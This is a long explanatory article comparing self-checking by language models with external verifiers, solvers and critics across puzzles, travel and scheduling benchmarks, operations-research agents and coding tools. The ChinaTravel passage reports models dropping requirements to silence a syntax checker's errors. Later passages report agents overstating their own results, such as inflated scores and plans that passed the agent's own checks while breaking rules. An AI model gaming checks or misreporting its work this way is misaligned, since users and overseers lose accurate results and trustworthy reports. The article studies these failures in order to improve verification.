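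By the same calculation, self-checking helps in Blocksworld. Of 100 plans, 40 are correct, and GPT-4 rejects about 6 of those and 49 of the 60 wrong ones. Only 6 of the 55 retries need to succeed to break even. More than that did, so accuracy rose from 40% to 55%. But GPT-4 accepts 11 wrong plans in the first round, and later rounds can't correct them.

In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected almost everything, so the loop usually ran out of rounds. In the Game of 24, false acceptances accumulated. A judge that accepts 10.4% of wrong expressions has an 81% chance of accepting at least one of 15 wrong expressions.

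Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step before its verdict largely solved the problem in the Game of 24. False acceptances fell to 0.2% and false rejections to 4.3%, and the self-checking loop solved 32% of the puzzles, close to the 38% with a sound verifier. The checks needed 17 times as many output tokens. On colouring, GPT-4 still rejected 60% of correct answers and the loop solved none of the problems. Checking a colouring takes a comparison for every connection, which gave GPT-4 many more chances to make a mistake than the three small calculations needed to check a Game of 24 expression. In Blocksworld, the loop's accuracy changed little, from 55% to 53%.

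### Correct answers behind earlier gains

Several papers from 2023 reported that models improve their answers by reviewing them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced some of these gains to the fact that the earlier experimenters compared each answer with the known correct one and stopped the revision as soon as the two matched.

With that rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. When GPT-3.5 itself decided whether to keep its answer, accuracy after two rounds was 74.7%. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with the correct answers and fell to 89.0% without them. The largest difference was on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, where GPT-3.5 started at 75.8% and ended at 89.7% with the correct answers and 41.8% without them.

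These experiments also change only the checker, but the checker uses the correct answers, and anyone who already had those would not need the model. Multiple-choice questions also exaggerate the benefit of checking, because each "wrong" verdict eliminates one of a few options. Eliminating a few answers hardly helps with a colouring puzzle, because so many others are possible.

Huang and colleagues found a second problem in an experiment where a model had to write a passage using 20 to 30 given words. Only the feedback prompt had clearly told the model to use all of them. Self-correction originally raised the share of words used from 53.0% to 61.1%. When the researchers put the requirement into the first prompt, the model used 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%. The original experiment had partly measured the benefit of stating the requirement, so a fair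 comparison of checkers needs a first prompt that contains every requirement the checker will apply.

### A bare verdict or a detailed one

In Stechly and colleagues' experiment, naming the first error instead of giving a bare verdict made a large difference only in Blocksworld, where accuracy rose from 60% to 87%. Listing every error there gave 83%. The three levels of detail gave 38%, 37% and 34% on colouring, and 10%, 8% and 6% in Mystery Blocksworld. The Game of 24 had only two levels, which gave 36% and 38%.

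The paper does not explain the exception, but the two Blocksworld variants suggest a reason. Their problems have the same structure and the same validator produced the messages for both, but detail helped only when the words were familiar. GPT-4 could probably connect "this block has another on top of it" with the obvious fix, moving the upper block first, but could not make a similar connection with "succumb" and "pain". In the other two puzzles, the error message gives less information about the solution. Learning that an expression equals 18 does not reveal which one equals 24, and recolouring one point can create a conflict with another.

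Plain resampling did about as well as feedback everywhere except Blocksworld. It is also cheaper per attempt, because the prompt does not grow with each failure. With 25 samples, accuracy reached 42% on the Game of 24, 44% on colouring, 72% on Blocksworld and 14% on Mystery Blocksworld. With 150 samples, GPT-4 solved 70% of the Game of 24 puzzles. Tree of Thoughts, in which the model builds solutions in steps and rates the partial ones, had scored 74% on the same puzzles at a similar cost.

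Some later models still make poor use of explanations. *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that models resist external feedback, and that overconfidence, familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning do not explain why. But feedback can move a model towards the correct answer. *interwhen* (2026) describes a test that replayed saved reasoning from a Qwen3 model working on mazes and maps, with and without the verifier's messages. The messages significantly raised the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Extra attempts cannot explain the increase, because the reasoning was otherwise identical.

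The most recent evidence is from *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026), which asked five models to prove that two versions of a program behave the same, for 200 pairs of programs. A checker tested each step and how the steps fit together. It accepted 56.4% of the proofs without feedback, and 80% when it told the models which step had failed and let them revise. Some of that increase comes from the extra attempts. But detailed feedback suits a long proof with one faulty step, because the model can repair that step instead of starting over.

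Detailed error messages should therefore be compared with plain resampling at the same cost. If they do no better, the checker's verdict alone is enough.

### A self-check that follows the rules

In December 2025 a team at Google DeepMind obtained much better results from self-checking. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro write a plan, then criticise and revise it up to ten times. The critique prompt contained the formal rules of the puzzle and a procedure for checking each action. The model had to look up the action's preconditions (what must be true before the action is possible), test whether they held, and write out the new state.

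For comparison, the researchers ran the same loop with an external validator replacing the self-critique. Logistics is a puzzle about delivering packages by truck and plane, and Mini-Grid is one about finding keys and crossing rooms.

| Task | First plan | Self-critique | External validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 89.3% (five votes) | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
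| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 37.8% (five votes) | 37.3% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |
| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |

In the rows marked "five votes", the model criticised each plan five times and the majority verdict counted. Without voting, accuracy on the smaller Blocksworld problems was 85.5%. Self-critique gave most of the validator's benefit on the easier tasks but less than a third of it on the hard version of Mini-Grid.

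The two studies used different models and prompts. GPT-4 planned in ordinary English, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, a newer model, planned in a formal planning language. Gemini also saw 16 solved examples before writing its first plan. For its best Blocksworld results, it was also shown eight worked critiques, which the researchers had selected so that their verdicts agreed with the external validator's. The researchers therefore used a program to help prepare the self-check, but not to run it.

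Bohnet and colleagues tested how much the critique prompt mattered by removing parts of it one after another, on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with up to seven blocks. Accuracy was 79.5% with the full prompt but no worked critiques. It fell to 74.4% without the rules of the puzzle, and to 64.0% without the three-step procedure as well. Removing the instruction to verify every action, which left only a request for step-by-step reasoning, lowered accuracy to 57.5%, barely above the 56.1% for first plans.

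That last result resembles GPT-4's. Step-by-step reasoning had cut the share of bad Blocksworld plans that GPT-4 accepted from 18.6% to 7.6%, but GPT-4 also rejected more good plans, and its self-checking loop solved no more problems. The detailed procedure is what helped Gemini, and it is essentially the validator's algorithm written out in words. But the model also matters. With the same kind of prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%, while the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld. Neither study tried the detailed prompt on the original GPT-4, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from the newer model.

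Accuracy alone understates the gap between self-critique and the validator. On problems with up to seven blocks, the loop with the validator failed on 7.3%, and in each case the system could report that it had no valid plan. With self-critique, 20.5% of the final plans were wrong. The most frequent error was a false acceptance, in which the model approved a faulty plan, so a user would have had no warning.

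The study refuted the general claim that models cannot improve their plans by checking them. It also shows that a self-check is a reasonable substitute for a checking program when someone can write down the rules and a procedure but has no program that applies them. In Blocksworld such a program exists and runs almost instantly, so the thousands of extra model calls produce a less reliable check.

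### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and they often check their work as they go. The first of them made the original puzzles much less informative. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) found that OpenAI's o1-mini solved 96% of the colouring problems, compared with 16% for GPT-4. The larger o1-preview solved 97.8% of standard Blocksworld problems.

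The researchers then made the puzzles harder and compared direct answers with a loop in which a sound verifier judged each answer and gave feedback. They also added Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares.

| Puzzle | o1-preview alone | o1-preview with verifier | o1-mini alone | o1-mini with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, at least 20 steps | 24% | 98% | 1% | 10% |
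| Sokoban | 13% | 44% | 11% | 13% |
| Colouring, 20 points | 64% | 94% | 50% | 84% |

The verifier helped a great deal when the model was close to the answer and much less when it was not, as with o1-mini on Blocksworld and Sokoban. Running o1-preview in the loop raised the cost from $52 to $139 for the 110 Blocksworld problems and from $43 to $203 for 55 games of Sokoban. The table shows the value of repeated attempts with a sound verifier. It does not compare the verifier with o1 judging its own answers, so it does not show how well the model could have checked them itself.

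A larger study from late 2025, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues), addresses that question by testing 37 open models as solvers and judges on nine tasks. It calculated the gain for each solver-judge pair as the precision ceiling minus the solver's own accuracy. The gain was smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from a different model family. Reasoning training made the Qwen models much better solvers, but it also made them more likely to accept their own wrong answers and reduced the gain from self-checking.

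One likely reason is that these models have already checked their work. Lu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% from the DeepSeek reasoning models, compared with 1–2% for older families. A model that misses an error on the first check will often miss it again. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) likewise reports only marginal gains from adding self-correction to reasoning models.

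The typical error has also changed. GPT-4's worst failure as a judge was rejecting correct colourings, but the later studies mostly report models accepting their own wrong answers, which further attempts cannot fix.

*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the cleanest comparisons, though only between model judges. Small open models answered each mathematics or science problem four times. When the answers differed, a judge assessed them, and a fixed rule either chose one or kept the majority answer. The researchers changed the judging model but kept the candidate answers, the prompt and the rule the same. On three benchmarks, a stronger model improved on the majority vote by 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 percentage points. When the solver judged its own answers, accuracy fell by 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points. The solvers approved their own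 reasoning about ten times as often as the stronger judge did.

The stronger judge had an advantage on some problems because it had already answered them correctly when the researchers were building the test. It had no such advantage on the unmodified problems, and the gains there were similar, at 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points.

In the same study, the judge did better when it reasoned freely than when a structured prompt made it quote the facts behind each solution and test its conditions one by one. The gains were 0.6, 3.7 and 9.2 points. This seems to contradict the Blocksworld result, where structure made the difference, but the tasks may explain why. The rules of Blocksworld completely determine whether a plan is valid, so a model that follows the procedure accurately must reach the right verdict. For a physics problem, a list of quoted facts and conditions does not settle whether a solution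 is correct.

Checking can also help a model when the verdict is not used to accept or reject an answer. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* describes a prompt that supplies an arbitrary answer, such as "1", and asks the model to check it before solving the problem. This cut Gemini 3 Pro's errors on GPQA science questions by about 30%, raising its accuracy to 94.9%. The check seems to make the model consider conditions it would otherwise neglect. It improves the model's answer, but a wrong answer can still get through.

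Results from 2026 show a smaller gap for frontier models, though an external check still finds errors in their work. The models in the study of equivalence proofs, which included GPT-6.1-Sol and Opus-5.5, accepted 27 of 411 individual claims that an automatic solver refuted (6.6%). With feedback from the checker, the two strongest models each produced proofs that passed more than 97% of the time. Without feedback, one had reached 94%, and Wang and colleagues' averages imply about 58% for the other, so even a very strong model sometimes gained a lot.

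An example from that study shows that an informal check can miss a false claim behind a correct answer. The researchers asked Opus-5.5 whether an optimised graphics program was equivalent to the original, and it correctly answered yes. It claimed in its explanation that two variables had the same values in both programs at the start of every pass through a loop. But the programs reset those variables at different moments, and in one run the values were 0 and 0 in the original and 5 and 0 in the optimised version. When Opus had to write a proof that a program could check, it gave a more complicated condition that covered this case.

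*MathConstraint* (2026) reports similar results for combinatorial problems, in which a model has to find an arrangement that satisfies a set of conditions or report that none exists. In one set of runs, an exact checker accepted 266 of GPT-5.5's 329 answers. Of the other 63, 44 were arrangements that broke the conditions, which a program can detect without knowing the right answer.

### From puzzles to other tasks

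All these puzzles come with a complete specification. The description of a graph lists every connection, and the rules of Blocksworld state every precondition. The experiments therefore measure how well different checkers enforce written rules. They cannot reveal an unenforced constraint, such as the quiet hotel room, because the program that checks answers inside the loop applies the same standard the researchers use to score them.

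A puzzle with an exact checker often has an exact solver too. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 standard Blocksworld problems in an average of 0.12 seconds each. o1-preview took 40 seconds and missed some, so the planner is the better choice for these problems. Search-then-verify is more useful when a request arrives in ordinary language, or when no practical solver exists but code can still check a proposal.

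A verifier that checks plans also cannot assess the claim that no plan exists. Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 impossible Blocksworld problems. It recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. A sound verifier would reject all 54 plans, and the system would abstain. But on a version with scrambled names, o1-preview also declared 11.5% of solvable problems impossible, and a plan checker cannot test such an answer because it contains no plan. The same problem arises when an agent reports that "no hotel meets your requirements", and checking that report means searching the whole database.

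Lu and colleagues found that the gains from a model judge were larger on Sudoku, logic problems and mathematics than on factual questions, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

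## Benchmark comparisons on travel, scheduling and optimization

A trip, timetable or delivery plan has to satisfy many rules at once, and breaking even one can make it useless. For example, nobody can follow an itinerary in which the second flight leaves before the first one lands. Small error rates also add up, so a model that satisfies each of ten independent rules 95% of the time will satisfy all ten in only about 60% of its plans.

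TravelPlanner, a benchmark from 2024, consists of requests to plan trips of three to seven days in the United States, using a database of 3.8 million flights, 9,552 restaurants and 5,064 places to stay. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares several methods on it. GPT-4, with all the necessary data in its prompt, satisfied 80% of the common-sense rules, but only 17% of its plans satisfied all of them, and 4.4% also met everything the user had asked for.

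Code can test most of these rules, but someone or something must first turn the user's request into tests.

### What a travel checker tests

The function below checks a plan for one day. Each item in the plan has an identifier, a start time and an end time. Everything else comes from the database.

```python
def check_day(plan, people, budget, start_place, db):
    failures, total = [], 0
    free_at, place = 0, start_place
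    for item in plan:                    # in the order of the day
        rec = db.get(item["id"])
        if rec is None:
            failures.append("no such item")
            continue
        total += people * rec["price"]
        if item["start"] < free_at + db.travel_time(place, rec["place"]):
            failures.append("cannot get there in time")
        if item["start"] < rec["opens"] or item["end"] > rec["closes"]:
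            failures.append("closed")
        free_at, place = item["end"], rec["place"]
    if total > budget:
        failures.append("over budget")
    return failures
```

If a plan ends lunch at 13:00 and starts a museum visit at 13:20, but the museum is 40 minutes away, the checking function reports a failure. It also reports a failure if the visit ends at 17:30 but the museum closes at 17:00. Longer trips need more rules of this kind. TravelPlanner's code also checks that no restaurant appears twice, that nobody drives their own car on a trip that includes a flight, and that each stay meets the hotel's minimum number of nights.

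The order of the tests matters, because a budget test is unreliable if the agent has misreported the prices. *VeriTrip* (2026), a travel benchmark based on web pages, first tests whether the itinerary has the required structure, then compares its facts with records, and then tests the budget and the sequence of events. *ChinaTravel* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a score that counts a user's requirements as met only if the plan is also possible according to the real database. One GPT-4o agent met all the stated requirements in 70.6% of the easier tasks, but none of its plans passed when the facts were also checked.

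A checker also has to follow the conventions of the task. In Natural Plan, another benchmark from 2024, one request is for a 21-day trip with stays in ten cities that add up to 30 days. This is possible because each of the nine flight days counts towards both cities. A program that counted every day once would reject every correct itinerary. Scoring for the benchmark's calendar task originally compared each answer with a single stored solution, although some problems had several, so correct answers were rejected until other researchers changed the scoring.

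The function above looks up `travel_time` in a table, as do TravelPlanner and ChinaTravel. *CRAFT* (2026), which describes a route planner, points out that a system can therefore score perfectly on these benchmarks without producing a route.

### LLM-Modulo on four scheduling tasks

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested LLM-Modulo, a design in which critics check a model's plans, on TravelPlanner and three tasks from Natural Plan. The results are dated because the models are from 2024, but they remain the main test of the design on everyday scheduling.

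The model proposed a plan, and a format critic checked whether a program could read it. If it could, the other critics checked the constraints. For the trips between European cities, separate critics checked the length of each stay, whether direct flights existed, and whether the traveller was in the right city for each event. The loop ran for up to ten rounds. For example, when GPT-4o-mini planned a three-day trip to Myrtle Beach, the critics flagged that the room required a longer stay and that one breakfast was not in the data.

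| Task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 2.78% → 15.00% | 8.33% → 23.89% | 4.44% → 25.00% |
| Trips between cities | 6.18% → 12.06% | 3.43% → 40.00% | 39.43% → 47.00% |
| Meeting friends | 32.8% → 51.9% | 49.1% → 59.8% | 57.1% → 69.5% |
| Calendar | 36.9% → 61.6% | 56.1% → 83.3% | 72.9% → 88.8% |

In each cell, the first figure is the accuracy of a single answer and the second is the accuracy with up to ten rounds of criticism. On TravelPlanner, the loop with GPT-4o found an acceptable plan for 43 of the 180 requests.

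The critics were the benchmarks' own scoring code, so false acceptances on TravelPlanner were impossible by definition. The test therefore measures how often a model finds a valid plan within ten attempts, not how good a checker a developer would write for a new task. In the meeting task, where the goal is to see as many friends as possible, the critic tested only whether each meeting could take place, so an approved schedule was not necessarily the best one.

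Gundawar and colleagues then tested changes to the loop, and the most effective on TravelPlanner was deleting rejected options from the data. If a hotel in Los Angeles requires a stay of at least seven nights and the traveller has only five, no later plan can use it, so the harness removed it from the next prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 21.11% in a new baseline run to 36.11%, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed, from 12.22% to 12.67%. Removing an option in code is more reliable than telling the model to avoid it, but GPT-4o-mini evidently had other difficulties.

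They tried the remaining changes on the calendar task with GPT-4o-mini:

- Asking for several schedules in each round raised accuracy after ten rounds from 61.6% to 87.4%, at the price of many more candidates.
- Adding "Think step-by-step" to the prompt raised it to 68.5%.
- A bare rejection did consistently worse than a full list of faults, while naming only the first fault did about as well as the full list.
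- Showing the model its earlier wrong plans helped, with little further gain beyond ten of them. Adding the critics' comments on those plans made no significant difference.

A stronger model, o1-preview, gained much more from the same design. Hao and colleagues cite a TravelPlanner score of 65% for o1-preview with LLM-Modulo. In their own test, the model scored 10% on its own.

### Letting a solver find the plan

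LLM-Modulo leaves the search to the model. Hao and colleagues instead had the model only describe the problem and used a solver, Z3, to find the plan. Z3 takes logical and arithmetic conditions and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist.

The model first rewrites the request as a list of steps in English and then turns each step into code. For a five-day trip to two cities, it creates a variable for the date of each of the three journeys. It sets the first to day 0 and the last to day 4, and requires the middle one to fall in between. Further conditions cover flights, rooms, meals and the budget. Z3 then searches for a combination that meets every condition.

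With Claude 3 Opus, this system produced a correct plan for 93.9% of TravelPlanner's 1,000 test requests. With GPT-4, it reached 90.2%, or 97.0% when GPT-4 first extracted the details of the request into a fixed form. A request took about four minutes and cost $0.74 with GPT-4. Writing the code took most of that time, and the solver took an average of 38 seconds.

A solver can also show that a request is impossible, which a plan checker cannot do. Z3 identifies the conflicting conditions, such as a flight on a route that no airline serves, and the model suggests a change. On 39 impossible requests, with simulated users who refused to give up certain preferences, the system reached a workable plan within ten rounds in 78.6% of cases on average. Without the solver, the rate was 25.2%, although that version had only one round to suggest changes.

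The two designs remove different errors. LLM-Modulo filters out plans that break a tested rule. A solver also takes over the search, applying every condition in its input, and will find a valid plan if one exists and time allows. Neither design catches mistakes in the conditions. Gundawar and colleagues avoided that risk by using critics supplied with the benchmark, but in the solver design the model writes the conditions anew for every request.

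TravelPlanner makes this translation unusually easy because its requests come from a template and combine only a few kinds of requirement. Hao and colleagues' prompts included worked examples of almost all of them. ChinaTravel is harder because its main test sets contain requests written by people, such as to limit spending on meals or arrive before six in the evening. Shao and colleagues had the model translate each request into a small Python-like language. A search program then built the itinerary step by step, backtracking whenever the itinerary broke a rule.

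With DeepSeek-V3 translating the requests, the search program produced a correct plan for 52.6% of the easier tasks and 37.0% of 154 human requests. LLM-Modulo, even with a perfect checker, reached at most 7.0% and 3.2%. After three to five rounds, each further round fixed no more than one error. Its prompt also included only a sample of the hotels, restaurants and sights, because the full list did not fit. With a perfect translation in place of the model's, the search program's results rose to 74.0% and 45.4%. Translation therefore caused some of the failures, but most of those on human requests remained, largely because the search often returned no plan.

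Problem size also limits solvers. Shao and colleagues tried a conventional optimisation solver, which needed about 600,000 conditions to represent a two-day trip with only 22 places and hourly time slots. It found solutions for 23% of two-day trips and 6% of three-day trips within 15 minutes per trip.

These models are all old now, but travel planning remained difficult for much newer agents. On the travel benchmark *TREK* (July 2026), the best system produced a perfect plan for 46.2% of the solvable tasks.

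In an intermediate approach, the model writes the search program's components instead of the conditions. Cao, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Thought of Search*, had models write one function that lists the possible next moves and another that recognises a finished solution. Unit tests found mistakes, such as accepting the numbers 24 and 1 as a finished Game of 24 when only one number should remain, and the model corrected its code. A standard search algorithm then used the functions to solve the problems without calling the model again. On each of five puzzles, most models reached 100% accuracy in at least one of five trials. The researchers still validated every solution, because passing some unit tests does not prove the functions correct.

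### Where translation fails

A translation that is too strict usually fails visibly. *TripScore* (2025) gives the example of a visitor to Beijing who has a meeting all day tomorrow and wants to rest on Thursday. The model required visits to attractions named "Meeting" and "Rest", which were not in the database, so the solver reported that no plan existed. In a warehouse task, Hao and colleagues found that the model sometimes required a robot's first and last work stations to also be its starting point, which contradicted the task list and left no solution.

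A translation that is too loose is more dangerous, because the solver returns a plan and the translation appears to have worked. *U-Define* (2026), which studies how people set rules for planners, reports that a model translated "at least one snack must be given to the cook during the cooking process" as a rule that someone gives the cook a snack at some point, which dropped the condition about cooking. In another of Hao and colleagues' tasks, the model omitted the rule that a robot must pick different blocks, and the solver picked the most valuable blocks several times.

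Automatic feedback can even cause models to omit requirements. In ChinaTravel, a syntax checker that did not test for completeness returned faulty translations to the model for up to five rounds. Syntax errors fell, but several models' translations also included fewer requirements, since deleting a line is an easy way to remove the error in it.

Models from 2026 still make these mistakes. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) asked models to write programs for 100 combinatorial problems and ran the programs on 4,577 instances. The programs were in plain Python, Python that calls a solver, or MiniZinc, a language for describing constraints to a solver.

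| Program | GPT-5.3-Codex, all instances | GPT-5.3-Codex, answers returned | Gemini 3.1 Pro, all instances | Gemini 3.1 Pro, answers returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | 63.4% | 81.2% | 60.6% | 85.6% |
| Python with a solver | 70.2% | 89.3% | 71.6% | 87.8% |
| MiniZinc with a solver | 52.2% | 92.4% | 54.4% | 92.5% |

Each figure is the share that a separate verifier accepted. A returned answer was more likely to be correct when the model called a solver, but 7% to 12% of those answers were still wrong. The researchers examined the 12 problems that produced most of the wrong answers from Python with a solver, across all three models in the study. In every case, the model had mistranslated the problem. Models silently dropped constraints in 38% of the wrong answers and mismatched the output format in 36%. In most of the rest, they mistook the task for a more familiar one or misread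 special values in the data, such as a zero that meant "no connection".

A solver's answer therefore needs a check too, and the check has to come from somewhere other than the conditions the solver used.

### Correlated specification errors

*ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) contains 107 tasks from operations research, the use of mathematics to make decisions such as how to schedule staff or route trucks. Each task has a written brief and data files. An agent has 45 minutes to write a program that produces a plan, and a hidden validator then scores the plan. A plan that breaks any hard rule scores zero.

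To pass, a plan must break no rules and have a low enough cost. The validator compares its cost with that of a reference plan and, where possible, with a proven lower bound. If the reference plan costs 100 and the lower bound is 95, a plan that costs 100 scores 0.5, one that costs 95 scores 1, and one that costs 105 or more scores 0. The pass mark is 0.4, so the plan must cost less than 101. The best of 14 combinations of model and harness, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex, passed 35.51% of the tasks. Errors in representing the problem caused 54.8% of all failures, and the agents' own checks missed many of them.

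In one task, a hospital has to assign 36 operations to 12 blocks of operating-room time, and all the rooms share a single robotic scope. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program that limited how often the scope was used each day and left time to prepare it between operations in the same room, but it did not prevent two rooms from using the scope at once. In the resulting schedule, two operations that required the scope both started at minute 15 on day 3, in different rooms.

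The agent also wrote a check, which examined each room separately and found no errors. In outline, the difference between that check and the one the task needed is small:

```python
def overlap(ops):
    ops = sorted(ops, key=lambda op: op.start)
    return any(b.start < a.end for a, b in zip(ops, ops[1:]))

# the agent's check: compare operations within each room
conflict = any(overlap(room.operations) for room in rooms)

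# the missing check: compare all operations that need the scope
conflict = overlap([op for op in all_operations if op.needs_scope])
```

The solver correctly reported that the schedule was optimal for the problem in its input, but the hidden validator rejected the schedule because it used two scopes and the hospital had only one. GPT-5.3-Codex solved the same task by representing each use of shared equipment as a time interval across all rooms.

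*VERAS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a correlated specification error, in which the solution and the check omit or misread the same requirement, usually because the same agent wrote both. The check may catch most programming mistakes, but the false acceptance rate in the earlier formula is close to 1 for this kind of wrong answer.

Optimisation makes the problem worse, because a plan that breaks a rule missing from the agent's check often scores better. In a factory task from ORAgentBench, every customer had to receive a minimum share of their order. GPT-5.4 assumed it could either refuse an order or deliver at least the minimum, and it wrote its check on the same assumption. Its plan left out three orders and had a projected profit about 5% higher than a plan that served everyone, so an agent choosing between the two by profit would have picked the invalid one.

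The same can happen with the objective. Qwen3.6 Plus misread how quickly the benefit of a cycling network declines with travel time. It used the same faulty function to improve its plan and to check it, so more search would only have improved the plan by the wrong measure. It reported a score of about 301 million, but the true score was 205 million, below the reference plan's 216 million.

Passing many checks does not guarantee a correct answer either. In another task, GPT-5.4 reported that 516 of its own checks had passed, but its plan exceeded Tuesday's limit on chicken production. The plan's objective value was also higher than a proven maximum for the task. Comparing the objective value with such a bound can expose a missing rule even when nobody has thought to test that rule.

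### VERAS

Ma and colleagues designed VERAS to catch such errors and use the evidence to decide what the agent should do next. A coding agent writes and runs a program as before, and VERAS then checks the plan in up to three ways.

A structural review checks whether the plan has all the required files and fields. Deterministic checks, which the paper calls observers, then test the plan against rules reconstructed from the task and report the size of each violation. They also record which rules they cover, so that finding no violation is not taken as proof that none exists. If rules remain uncovered, a separate model, the challenger, reads the task and the plan in a fresh context and looks for a counterexample. It cannot change any files. If it finds a problem, it names the rule, the affected records and the conflicting values.

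The controller first asks the agent to repair violations, then calls the challenger to look for untested rules, and finally asks for a better plan. It always follows this order but skips unnecessary stages. After each revision, it reruns the structural review and the deterministic checks. If the new plan is less complete or violates the tested rules more than the old one, the controller restores the old one. A revision that breaks an untested rule or raises the cost can still replace the old plan.

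With GPT-5.4, VERAS passed 46 of ORAgentBench's 107 tasks (42.99%), compared with the published result of 38 (35.51%) for Codex with the same model. Five of the eight extra passes came from the 34 hard tasks, of which VERAS passed 12 and Codex passed 7. Both passed 16 medium tasks. Of VERAS's plans, 67% broke no hard rule, compared with 57% of Codex's.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge important weaknesses in this comparison. They took the Codex result from the earlier paper instead of rerunning Codex, and they did not match the two systems' computing use. They had also inspected failures on individual benchmark tasks while developing VERAS, so the result does not show how well VERAS would do on new tasks.

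Chance also affects the scores. Li and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro three times on the same tasks. It passed 14 tasks every time and 47 at least once, so 33 tasks had mixed results. With that much variation, two runs of the same system would often differ by four or five tasks. A lead of eight is probably more than noise, but one run of each system is not enough to be sure. The older agent would also have passed one more task than VERAS if given three attempts and a perfect way of choosing between them.

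To find out which parts of VERAS mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time on six hard tasks.

| Version | Plans that broke no hard rule | Tasks passed | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 5 | 5 | 0.621 |
| No deterministic checks | 4 | 3 | 0.466 |
| No discarding of worse revisions | 5 | 2 | 0.409 |
| No repair stage | 2 | 2 | 0.237 |
| No challenger | not given | 0 | 0.054 |

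The challenger, a model, appears to have mattered more than the deterministic checks, and the records of the full benchmark run support this. The repair stage fixed 15 structural faults but reduced violations of the tested rules only three times, while the challenger reviewed 103 tasks. Code can enforce a rule only after it has been identified, and a second reading of the task may reveal one that the first missed. Even with a fresh context, the challenger can still misread the task in the same way as the agent.

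However, six tasks are too few to measure how much each part contributes. The full system's row also comes from the original benchmark run, while the other rows come from new runs. VERAS passed five of these six tasks but only 35% of hard tasks overall, so the full system might well have done worse on these six in a new run.

### Two industrial cases

Ma and colleagues also applied VERAS to two industrial problems, this time with GPT-5.6 Sol. The first was to divide 625,191 computing tasks between data centres in two Chinese cities to minimise the peak traffic between them. The existing assignment had a peak of 19,495 gigabits per second. Codex reduced it to 1,239 and VERAS to 1,111, 10.34% lower than Codex's result.

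A second VERAS run scored 1,567, about 27% worse than Codex, so the ranking depends on which run is chosen. The researchers had also seen scores for the test day during development. Codex alone cut the peak by 94%, so almost all of the improvement over the existing assignment came from having an agent write a placement program at all. Both agents' assignments would require moving about 25 petabytes of data.

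The second problem was to plan investment in an electricity network with 54 connection points, including where to install batteries, solar panels and wind turbines. VERAS's plan cost $39.424 million a year, 6.28% less than the $42.065 million plan from the better of two expert-designed models. Codex's plan cost $45.690 million.

Again, the researchers had separately selected the VERAS run that produced the $39.424 million plan. The run they made alongside Codex produced a $42.613 million plan, 6.7% cheaper than Codex's but 1.3% more expensive than the experts'. An independent program recalculated the cheaper VERAS plan's costs and constraints from its exported decisions and confirmed both. That plan is therefore valid for the network as specified, but the two runs give little evidence of how often VERAS would find one as cheap.

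## Trials on coding agents

Coding agents have more ready-made checks than travel planners. Most programming languages come with a compiler or type checker, and many projects have tests. An agent can run these itself, so the trials mostly measure how much results improve when the harness organises the checking instead of leaving it to the agent.

### What each tool establishes

A compiler translates source code into a form a machine can run, and it rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. A type checker, which many compilers include, checks whether each operation receives the kind of value it needs, such as a number instead of text. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Compilers and type checkers work without running the program, so they also cover code that no test reaches.

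```python
def total(nights: int, price: int) -> int:
    return price               # forgot to multiply by nights

assert total(1, 140) == 140    # passes
assert total(3, 140) == 420    # fails: the function returns 140
```

A type checker accepts this function because it takes two whole numbers and returns one. If the programmer had misspelled `price`, the checker would have reported the unknown name before any test ran. The three-night test finds the fault that the one-night test misses. Tests give no information about untried inputs, and only a formal proof covers them all.

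*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026), which studies how models choose library versions, breaks down the failures that a static type check could not detect. In 57% of them the program ran but did the wrong thing, and in 35% it crashed. Most of the rest were problems with the build or the environment. Of the tasks the type check flagged as incompatible, 8% ran correctly.

An agent revises a program by running one of these tools, reading the output, editing the code and running the tool again. A compiler reports the file and line of an error. A failing test provides a specific input on which the program is wrong, which the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) calls an executable counterexample. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026), giving models a compiler raised the share of programs that compiled by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points.

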